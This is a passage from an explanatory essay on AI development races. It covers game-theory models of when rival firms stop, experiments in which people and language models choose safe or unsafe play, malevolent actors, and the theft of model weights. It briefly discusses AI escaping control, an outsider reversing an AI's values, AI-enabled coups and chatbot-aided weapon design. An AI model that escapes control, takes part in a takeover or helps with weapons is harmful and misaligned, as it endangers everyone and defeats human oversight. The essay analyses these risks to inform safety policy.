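| Chance that the rival is rational | Stop together | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race forever |
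|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| 12% | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 3.52 | 2.46 | 1.49 | 1.18 |

At 5%, a firm does better by waiting than by stopping together with its rival, and better by racing than by stopping first. No firm ever stops first, so there is never anything to confirm, and every equilibrium in this low-trust zone ends in disaster.

At 12%, in the intermediate zone, the outcome depends only on what two rational firms expect of each other. Stopping together is better for them than waiting, so both can stop immediately. But racing is also better than stopping first, so if each expects the other to race, both race and disaster is certain.

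When trust is 30%, stopping first beats racing forever, so there is no equilibrium in which both firms are sure the race will never end. Two rational firms might still keep racing, each hoping the other will give in. Fudenberg and Koh show that the probability that they do so forever is at most the square of the ratio of the second threshold to the actual odds. That limit is 24% when trust is 30%, 4.4% at 50%, and 0.05% at 90%. Stopping immediately also remains an equilibrium.

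These figures apply only when both firms really are rational. If one of them isn't, the disaster happens whatever the other does. A firm that stops at 30% trust still thinks there is a 70% chance that its restraint is wasted. It stops because restraint costs less than half a year's profit if wasted and could be worth much more otherwise.

In the model, an endless race becomes inevitable only if a firm is more than 91% sure that its rival will never stop. The model counts a disaster only as an end to profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took account of the losses to everyone else.

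Suppose a careful developer considers a disaster as bad as losing another 100 years of its current profit. If its rival never stops, the developer faces this extra loss whether it races or not, so it loses no more by stopping in vain than it did before. If its rival is rational, stopping first is now much more beneficial. In the example, the developer should then stop first if it sees more than about a 1.4% chance that its rival would follow, instead of 17.4%. So for a developer that fears catastrophe enough, the assumption that its rival is reckless justifies racing only if that assumption is close to certain.

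### Why faster detection can prevent an early stop

Better monitoring makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting more attractive. A firm that is supposed to stop at the same time as its rival can instead keep racing until it confirms that the rival has stopped. Waiting means years of danger if confirmation takes years, but if confirmation comes quickly, waiting adds little danger and keeps the firm from stopping beside a rival that never will. If both firms wait, however, neither stops.

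In the example, *V*<sub>wait</sub> rises from 4.1 to 6.9 as the average delay falls from four years to one. Stopping together always yields 10, so the advantage of stopping without proof shrinks. Fudenberg and Koh follow what happens when the odds of a rational rival are 0.09, or a probability of about 8.3%:

| Average delay | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Both stop immediately, or both race forever |
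| Between 6.7 months and 2.3 years | Both race forever |
| Less than 6.7 months | One can stop first and the other follows |

Faster detection doesn't restore the original joint stop, because each firm would still rather wait for the other. Two firms that planned to stop together would both break the plan. Faster detection does let one firm stop first without any assurance, because it can count on a rational rival to react in time.

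Better monitoring can't fully replace trust either. Even with immediate detection, a firm in the example won't stop first unless it thinks there is at least a 4.7% chance that its rival is rational. When that chance is 8.3%, two rational firms still have up to a 30% chance of racing to disaster, even with immediate detection.

The harmful range depends on the level of trust. At 12% trust there is none, because as the average delay falls, stopping first becomes worthwhile at about 14 months, before the joint stop breaks down at about a year. Above roughly that level of trust, faster detection never rules out both ways of stopping. The effect therefore matters mainly when the two sides trust each other very little, and a firm or government that wants to improve monitoring could avoid most of it by moving to very fast detection in one step.

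### Ruined by suspicion alone

In the low-trust zone, two firms that would both gladly stop will race until a disaster ends them both, because each thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops. Given that belief, racing is each firm's best choice, even though each expects little more than one year's worth of profit when it could have had ten.

Nothing that happens during the race corrects a firm's belief that its rival may never stop, because a rational firm that distrusts its rival behaves exactly like a firm that will never stop. In the low-trust zone, a competitor's speed is therefore no evidence that it would build AI no matter what.

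The suspicion has to be extreme in the example, but that is partly because the hazard is so high and the firms are so patient. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and the discount rate 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same formulas put the low-trust zone at anything below 64% and the high-trust zone at anything above 90%. Two rational firms that each consider the other 60% likely to be rational will then race to disaster in every equilibrium. (These values also meet a condition that Fudenberg and Koh state but their own example breaks, that *r* be greater than α − β. The threshold formulas don't need it.)

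Doubts about a rival can do harm even when they are very small. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries deciding whether to buy new weapons, in what is almost certainly a stag hunt. A tiny share of governments would buy them in any case. Others are almost as eager, and the small risk of facing one of these governments is enough to make them buy too. This raises the risk of facing an armed neighbour, so slightly more peaceful governments also buy, and so on. If governments differ enough in how much they want weapons, an arms race can be the only equilibrium, even though each thinks it extremely unlikely that the other is truly aggressive.

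This chain reaction can't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it has only two types of firm and all the rational ones are identical. Real AI companies differ in how much they want to win and how much danger they accept, so the trust they need may be higher than the model suggests.

Baliga and Sjöström also offer a remedy that is missing from *Racing to Ruin*. If governments can exchange messages before they decide, and truly aggressive ones are rare, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. This is surprising, because governments can lie without penalty and even an aggressive one would like its neighbour to disarm. It works because moderately tough governments care most about knowing what the other side will do. They admit to being hawkish, which makes the other side more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty. Peaceful and very aggressive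 governments both claim to be doves, and since the very aggressive ones are rare, the claim is usually true.

Talking helps two rivals under pressure that misjudge each other, but it gives a malevolent actor an opportunity to deceive. Britain signed a naval agreement with Hitler in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, and Hitler had no intention of respecting it.

### What the trust result depends on

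The trust thresholds are for two firms. With more firms, a developer has to trust all its rivals at once, because one firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster. If the developer gives each of five rivals an independent 10% chance of being such a firm, it is only 59% sure that none of them is.

The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, so it leaves out a rival that is rational but sceptical of the danger. In the example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, so a firm that believed the hazard was below that would continue even after it saw its rival stop. It would look crazy to the other firm. But good evidence that the true hazard was 1 would lead the sceptical firm to stop, whereas nothing changes a crazy type in the model.

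In the model, danger ends when both firms stop, which would be true if the risk came from reaching new capabilities. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping only keeps the hazard from getting worse. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms must then weigh the proportional gain from advancing against λ′(*t*)/(*r* + λ(*t*)), where λ′(*t*) is how fast the hazard is rising. A higher λ(*t*) lowers this ratio because firms already in great danger have little future left to protect. A severe but steady hazard therefore no longer stops anyone. In the market-share example, the stopping point disappears because the ratio stays below 0.4 and the gain is 0.8.

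Only the leading firm creates danger in the model, so a firm that stops while its rival keeps racing saves nobody. If each firm added some risk of its own, stopping alone would do some good. But Fudenberg and Koh suspect that the remaining firm, facing a lower hazard, might then race for longer.

The assumption that firms can't restart matters most for policy. In the model, a company that stops gives up its place permanently, based on a guess about its rival. Actual companies could slow down for three months, see what their competitors do, and speed up again if nobody follows. That would make it much less risky to find out what kind of rival they have. But a reversible stop also reassures others less, and it undermines the argument that rational firms never pass the stopping point. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to restart could keep a race going past that point, or could make both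 firms stop well short of it.

### When firms can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, has no crazy firms and lets firms change speed. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of full speed, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. To compare different patterns of danger, they use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard under which an endless race from a safe start would be worth the same as under the actual pattern.

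The three regions of hazard have simple boundaries:

- **Low, below (1 − *g*)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium and keeping pace with safety research is not.
- **Middle, up to (1 − *g*)α:** both are equilibria.
- **High, above (1 − *g*)α:** keeping pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, slowing down isn't worthwhile even if both firms do it. A leader that slows to the safe pace while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger.

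With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The best policy depends on whether the rival is reckless only when the hazard is between them. Below 0.5, a profit-seeking firm races even if it trusts its rival completely, and above 1, a leader shouldn't race permanently even against a rival that does. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. If *g* rises to three quarters, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.9 is now above both instead of between them.

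If the firms have already gone too far beyond what safety research can handle, they keep racing even in the equilibrium that normally keeps them to a safe pace. This is because safety research would take too long to catch up, and their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime.

The firms also need to see each other's progress. AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, rivals don't know about it, and it brings in no profit and creates no danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds.

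The firms cannot keep to a safe pace at any lag if the effective hazard is low, but they can at any lag if it is high. At intermediate hazards, provided that the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)α, they can do so only if the lag is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time, but with a hazard of 0.7 it is only 0.20. So firms have to reveal their internal progress sooner when the danger is smaller, because the fear of a race then deters them less from exceeding the safe pace. An endless race also remains an equilibrium at every lag, under the weaker definition of equilibrium that this part of the paper uses.

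Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a company, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. In this model, a shorter lag can only help safe pacing, because secrecy benefits only a firm that cheats. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could do harm because a firm that doubted its rival used the news as a reason to wait. In the later model, neither firm doubts that the other is rational, so an evaluator has to report only what a company is building, not whether it would ever stop.

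## Experiments on why people choose the unsafe option in a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's low-trust zone, a firm that would gladly stop behaves exactly like one that never will. Both race, so observers can't tell them apart by their speed. Experiments can test whether the same is true of people by measuring participants' appetite for risk before a race and checking whether it explains their choices during it.

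### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company racing for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, losing the rest mostly because of time limits. The average age was 28, and 44% were South African.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end.

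The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

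The paper's formulas give these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice, and choosing it is not reckless. At the two higher levels, players limited to these two strategies are in a stag hunt. At 90%, a better reply to a rival who always chooses Unsafe is to play Safe once and Unsafe from then on. A player who does this stays half a step behind, never wins, never risks a setback and earns about 16.6 points.

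### What predicted an unsafe choice

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They added the 10% group later. South Africans made up 69% of that group but only 23% of the 60% group, so the difference between 64% and 56% may partly reflect who took part.

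Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Their choices did not significantly predict how often they played Unsafe, even when the analysis included the opponent's last move and the state of the race.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it too were about 2.3 times as high, enough to turn an even chance into 70%. Polborn's model predicts roughly this behaviour, with careful players matching the reckless one.

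Being behind mattered less, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate changed sign, so those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

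Even the effect after two Safe choices could have a cause other than fear of losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payments at almost no risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again on new data. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, the estimate for the opponent's last move is less than half as large and just short of statistical significance. But that adjustment may go too far, because the players were strangers paired at random, and a pair in which both were reckless may be the result of one influencing the other.

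### Character or situation

The experiment doesn't show that the situation makes people reckless almost regardless of their character, because a gamble for up to £1.40 measures only how someone feels about risking their own money. It doesn't measure how badly they want to beat a rival, or whether they would mind harming other people. Someone who cared nothing for anyone else's life might well take the certain 28 points. The researchers also didn't measure the psychopathic or sadistic traits associated with malevolent actors.

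First-round choices are better evidence of character, because players made them before they had seen anything of each other. Participants who opened with Unsafe had about 24% higher odds of choosing it later, after controlling for the other factors. This result is only marginally significant, but it suggests that people came to the game with some tendency towards safe or unsafe play.

Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the same data and tried to predict each choice from both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the risk level and the round number. With Safe and Unsafe choices weighted equally, their predictions were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

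Scientists' careers provide stronger evidence for the role of the situation. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who compete to be first to publish the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. More promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and did worse work on them. These patterns were weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. People who are less eager to win may choose such jobs, so character could still explain part of the difference. But scientists rushed the most promising projects even though careful work would be most useful there.

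### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven commercial language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time.

The models' play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Similar averages could also come from different ways of playing. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its opponent's last move carried only 7% of the weight in predicting its choices, compared with 48% for people.

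Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Given the payoffs, this is close to the best strategy for a player whose rival thinks exactly as it does. The model and its copy therefore made the same moves, so nobody can tell from these races whether either was responding to the other.

The researchers added a description of the company's executive to the models' instructions, using a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People at opposite ends of the gamble scale differed by only about five points. Because the description was a kind of order, this result is not evidence that the models have a cautious or risk-loving character of their own.

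It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on an eighth, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected earnings 17% of the time. Good recall of the rules is weak evidence that a model can plan in such a game. The results may be useful to someone who wants to let one of these models make competitive decisions, but they are not a substitute for evidence about human developers.

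### What an observer can learn from a rival's shortcuts

A competitor that skips a safety test may be indifferent to catastrophe or merely under pressure. The race experiment suggests that the skipped test alone does little to show which, because ordinary people often take a shortcut after their opponent does.

Seeing a rival cut corners during a race is weak evidence that it is indifferent rather than pressured, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is 20% likely to be indifferent and 80% likely to be pressured. An indifferent rival cuts corners 95% of the time, whatever its competitors do. A pressured one does so 90% of the time while its competitors are cutting corners and 30% of the time once they have stopped. If the analyst sees the rival cut corners while its competitors are doing the same, the chance that it is indifferent rises from 20% to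 only 21%. If the rival cuts corners after its competitors have visibly stopped, the chance rises to 44%.

In the experiment, winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe is faster. A race therefore tends to put reckless players in the lead, so the leader's behaviour may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

The analyst's judgment about why a rival cuts corners matters because penalties suit a rival that is indifferent to safety, while one under pressure mainly needs proof that the others have stopped cutting corners. Cutting corners in response gives a pressured rival another reason to do the same, and its next shortcut then seems to confirm that it was reckless all along.

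A friendly first move might show what kind of rival made it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates. Some players were benign, earning most if both sides cooperated, and others were hostile, earning most by exploiting a cooperator. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign. They played two rounds, with the first worth anywhere from a fifth as much as the second to twice as much.

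When the first round was worth a fifth as much, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, because hostile players could pretend to be benign while giving up little. When it was worth twice as much, benign players made nearly 85% of them, but they were much less willing to take the chance of cooperating. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round's stakes were in between.

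The experiment was based on the political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory that rational benign players can always find a first step that works, however little they trust each other. But when the students knew that their partner had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at the medium stakes. A developer that wants to test a rival should therefore choose a concession that an indifferent company would be reluctant to copy, and it should expect even a well-meaning rival to hesitate.

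### Risking one's own prize and risking everyone's lives

Participants in the race experiment did not risk a catastrophe. A setback cost the winner their own earnings, a few pounds at most, and left the loser no worse off. Many people who would gamble with their own bonus would probably refuse to gamble with everyone's lives. If so, a developer that takes that gamble has shown a willingness to endanger others that no participant showed, and comparing it to ordinary people under pressure is too lenient.

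This is a serious objection, and it also limits what we can learn from the experiment about the formal models. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, but this doesn't support Tan's argument that a greater risk of shared ruin doesn't deter racers. In Tan's calculation, the danger doesn't affect a racer's choice because the rival would impose it anyway, whereas each player in the experiment could avoid all risk of a setback by choosing Safe.

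In Gan's model, AI companies race partly to get ahead and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. The race experiment includes the contest to get ahead but not the shared danger, and Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much that leaves out. If racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest and the rest to the shared danger. If that chance is 25%, the contest's share is only 44%.

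Other experiments do include a shared loss, and people often fail to prevent it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original game, in which six people each received €40 and had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. If they fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept, depending on the version. Even when the chance was 90%, only about half the groups reached the target.

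Groups are more likely to fail when they don't know where the danger begins. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 90% of groups that knew they needed $120 contributed enough, compared with 30% of groups for whom $120 was the average of the possible targets. AI developers are closer to the second case, since nobody knows how capable a system can be before people lose control of it. Small disasters along the way may not help much. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* reports a newer version of the game in which repeated damage did not reliably lead groups to do more.

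These results weaken the objection, because they show people letting a shared loss happen even though they cared about avoiding it. They don't answer the objection, because the participants could lose only money, and none of them could win a prize by beating the others, as an AI developer can.

The small stakes are a lesser worry, because position can also affect risk-taking when much more is at stake. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professionals competing for large rewards and found that those just behind the leaders took greater risks. The professionals were weightlifters, who must announce how much they will try to lift, according to an earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*. Risk-taking rose from first place to sixth and then fell towards the bottom of the ranking,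 so a competitor who is far behind may become more cautious. Unlike an unsafe choice in an AI race, a failed lift does not threaten anyone else's survival.

Leaders may also respond to experiments much as other people do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 results from parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens and found a significant difference in only 19, according to Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. Some real differences may have gone undetected, and the participants were individuals answering for themselves. Participants in the race experiment had two minutes for each choice, whereas a company or government can take months over a decision and must answer to lawyers, investors or voters.

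## Leaders and groups who want to do harm

Most people who take shortcuts in a race would rather nobody got hurt. A few enjoy hurting others or don't care whether they do, and some of them have ruled large countries. If such a person gained lasting control of the world through AI, the result could be worse than human extinction, because the ruler could keep people alive and make them suffer. That looks like the best reason for a careful developer to build AI first. But most malevolent actors can't build the most advanced systems themselves, and a careful developer that hurries may end up building one that they use.

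### The dark traits

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with no interest in morality and an obsession with power or wealth. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt, and sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain. Everyone has these traits to some degree. Many people enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed, for example, but very few would kill their old friends to secure power. The traits also tend to occur together.

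Althaus and Baumann's main evidence is historical. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed. Speer claimed that Hitler watched the film repeatedly, but this claim is no more reliable than Speer's claim that Hitler feared burning up the Earth.

Hindsight may have shaped this list. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may see more signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. Their examples of autocrats with kinder personalities have a similar problem, since they include Marcus Aurelius, who spent much of his reign at war, and Atatürk, who put down Kurdish revolts by force. A fairer test would rate leaders' personalities using only records from before they took power, then compare those ratings with the harm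 they later did.

There are reasons to expect malevolent people to reach power unusually often. They tend to want it more, and charm and deceit can help them get it. In a violent or unstable country, people who refuse to betray or murder their rivals are at a disadvantage. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay that Althaus co-wrote, describes a study in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits. The gap is large, but candidates and students differ in many other ways, and both groups rated themselves.

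Nobody knows how common such people are, because the answer depends heavily on the definition. The same essay cites an analysis of 16 samples of adults that puts psychopathy at 4.5% across all the tests, but at 1.2% on a checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. One survey of 43,000 Americans implies that either 6.2% or 1% have narcissistic personality disorder, depending on whether at least one symptom or all of them must cause problems. Even 1% matters when many people have access to a dangerous system, because a random group of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one such person.

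### Character or institutions

Ideology may be a stronger cause of atrocities than personality. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines movements that are certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil, and accept any means of winning. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800. Totalitarian regimes account for about 60% of deaths from mass violence in that period and democracies for less than 3%.

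These classifications involve many judgment calls. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a critic points to the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. Counting deaths by the type of regime that did the killing can miss such help. More broadly, the critic worries that people who consider their own worldview rational and benevolent can also be dangerous.

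Althaus and Baumann accept that ideologies have probably affected history more than individual personalities have. But they argue that many people already work against dangerous ideologies, and that an ideology leaves its leaders plenty of room to act differently. Khrushchev broadly shared Stalin's beliefs but did much less harm as leader. This is a good example, but it also supports the other side, because Khrushchev had helped carry out Stalin's purges. A man who was comparatively restrained in charge had done terrible things as a subordinate. Keeping cruel people out of the top job would therefore help, but the job would still be dangerous if its holder could order anything.

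A personality test could miss a fanatic, who may score low on every dark trait and sincerely want to do good. For AI policy, fanatics who want to harm their enemies still count as malevolent actors.

### When a rival's victory is worse than extinction

In the comparison of pausing and racing, *v* is the value of the rival's success, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the careful developer's own success is 1. If the rival is malevolent, *v* could be negative.

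Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) leans towards the view that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans. One reason it gives is that people willing to seize the world are more likely than others to have dark traits. Another is that they may act out of sadism or revenge, which seems less likely for an AI. It also gives a reason for hope, since people are often cruel in order to get something, and a ruler who already has everything has less need to be. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version recalls that several people had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

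Fanatics may be more dangerous than sadists in this respect. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus points out that they may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count most of humanity as wrongdoers. The fanaticism essay reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people forever, chose "forever" again in a separate question, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers. These percentages come from fewer than 200 people per country on average, and agreeing with a survey statement is very different from acting on it, though a future ruler with such views might have the means to do so.

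Even a small chance of such a ruler can make *v* negative, because *v* is an average. Suppose a person who seizes power has a 90% chance of being merely selfish, an outcome worth 0.3, and a 10% chance of being sadistic on a vast scale, an outcome worth −5. Then *v* is −0.23.

Suppose a malevolent rival is certain to build AI if the careful developer pauses, and *v* is −2. With the other numbers as in the first case of the original comparison, pausing is worth −1.4 and racing is worth 0, so racing is better by 1.4, compared with only 0.25 when *v* was 0.5. Racing also becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival builds exceeds about 39%, instead of 55%.

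This is the strongest case for racing, but the same reasoning would favor even a race that was certain to kill everyone, because that race would be worth 0 and pausing would be worth less. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a *v* of −2 corresponds to an enmity of 3, well above the maximum of 1 they considered. A careful developer that believes its rival is malevolent can prefer a disaster to the rival's victory, and it may be wrong about the rival. Althaus and Baumann think people are too eager to see their political opponents as malevolent and too willing to overlook misdeeds on their own side.

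People also make the opposite mistake of trusting leaders who want to do harm. Churchill said that poor Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong to trust Stalin.

A negative *v* also changes the value of sharing safety research. In Grace's spreadsheet model, safety work that carried over to the rival was a benefit. But if the rival is a sadist, an AI that reliably follows orders may be worse than one that escapes control and kills everyone. So there is a case for keeping some control methods away from malevolent actors. Keeping all safety research secret would probably be a mistake, though, because merely careless developers would lose access to it too, and they likely outnumber the malevolent ones.

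### How a malevolent actor could get AI

Few malevolent actors have the money, chips and staff to compete with the leading companies. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) sets out how such an actor could get control of AGI. Buhler imagines a well-meaning laboratory that is close to building AGI and a malevolent one that wants it.

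The malevolent laboratory might be a serious competitor from the start. If not, its staff could steal what they need from the well-meaning laboratory through hacking, infiltration or bribery. They could also buy it from a criminal who had broken in, or use it if the criminal published it. Or a malevolent person might already have authority over the well-meaning laboratory's AI, as a key employee or as an official in a government that can give the laboratory orders.

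An outsider might also corrupt the AI directly, for example by reversing the values it already has. The result could be especially terrible if the AI had cared about everyone's welfare, so a laboratory that gave its AI good values would have more to fear from this attack.

A malevolent actor can also do enormous damage as an ordinary user. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) distinguishes this danger from the danger of AI itself. His example of the first is a bad actor who uses a chatbot to design a very lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. He compares the second, an AI more powerful than people, to an alien spaceship on its way to Earth. Jones then uses a single probability of extinction to work out how much to spend on safety. But a developer deciding how fast to go needs to consider the two dangers separately,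 because the risk from bad actors depends heavily on how many people can use the technology.

Jones remarks that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. Suppose each holder of some weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody uses it that year is about 0.1% with nine holders and 63% with 10,000.

Lack of skill has held some groups back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 and harmed nobody, partly because it had used a harmless strain. AI can "lower existing expertise barriers" by gathering and interpreting information about weapons, warns the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't take it back when somebody finds a way around its safeguards.

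AI could also help a small group seize power. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI could do their work, that check would be much weaker. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay from May 2026, predicts that other companies' models, and eventually open ones, will catch up with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. It argues that far fewer people would then be needed to disrupt a country's politics by attacking its digital infrastructure. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, so this argument is a better reason to expect instability than an AI-enabled dictatorship.

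### Adding theft to the comparison

When a malevolent actor is unlikely to build AI but might steal it, a careful developer can make things worse by moving fast. Suppose the actor has only a 2% chance of building AI if the careful developer pauses. If *v* is still −2 and the other numbers are unchanged, pausing is worth about 0.85.

If the careful developer builds, it has nobody to race, so suppose its own risk of catastrophe, *c*, is only 5%. Let *s* be the chance that the malevolent actor gets hold of the finished system and manages to take control with it. If the system is just as likely to cause a catastrophe in the actor's hands, building is worth

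(1 − *c*)[(1 − *s*) + *sv*].

| Chance that the actor takes the system and prevails | Value of building |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.38 |

Without theft, the careful developer should build, but pausing is better once *s* exceeds about 3.4%. If the thief were an ordinary competitor with a *v* of 0.5, the developer could accept a chance of theft of up to about 13%. Delay is also worthwhile if the developer uses it to improve security. Reducing *s* from 10% to 2% raises the value of building from 0.67 to 0.89, and in this example the actor cannot overtake the developer in the meantime.

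These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out other developers. If a reckless company is going to build a similar system anyway, the malevolent actor can steal that one. If each system has an independent 10% chance of ending up in the wrong hands, the chance that at least one does is 19%. The careful developer's restraint would lower this to 10%, removing almost half the danger. It would achieve much less if thieves always targeted the least protected company.

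The stronger argument for building is that a careful developer could use its AI for defence. In Buhler's scenario, the malevolent laboratory's AI causes a lasting catastrophe only if no other AI immediately overpowers it. A thief who copies a model doesn't get the developer's chips, so the developer could run many more copies. This is a good reason to want careful developers near the front of the race, but having more copies helps less against someone who only wants to destroy and doesn't need to win. A lead of several months also offers little protection from theft, because the thief gets the results of those months too.

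### Security before speed

Developers are not well prepared for the most capable thieves. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report that its chief executive wrote with RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, and defines five levels of security. Lisa Thiergart explains in the talk *Security* that level 1 stops only amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs or insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. She estimated that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3.

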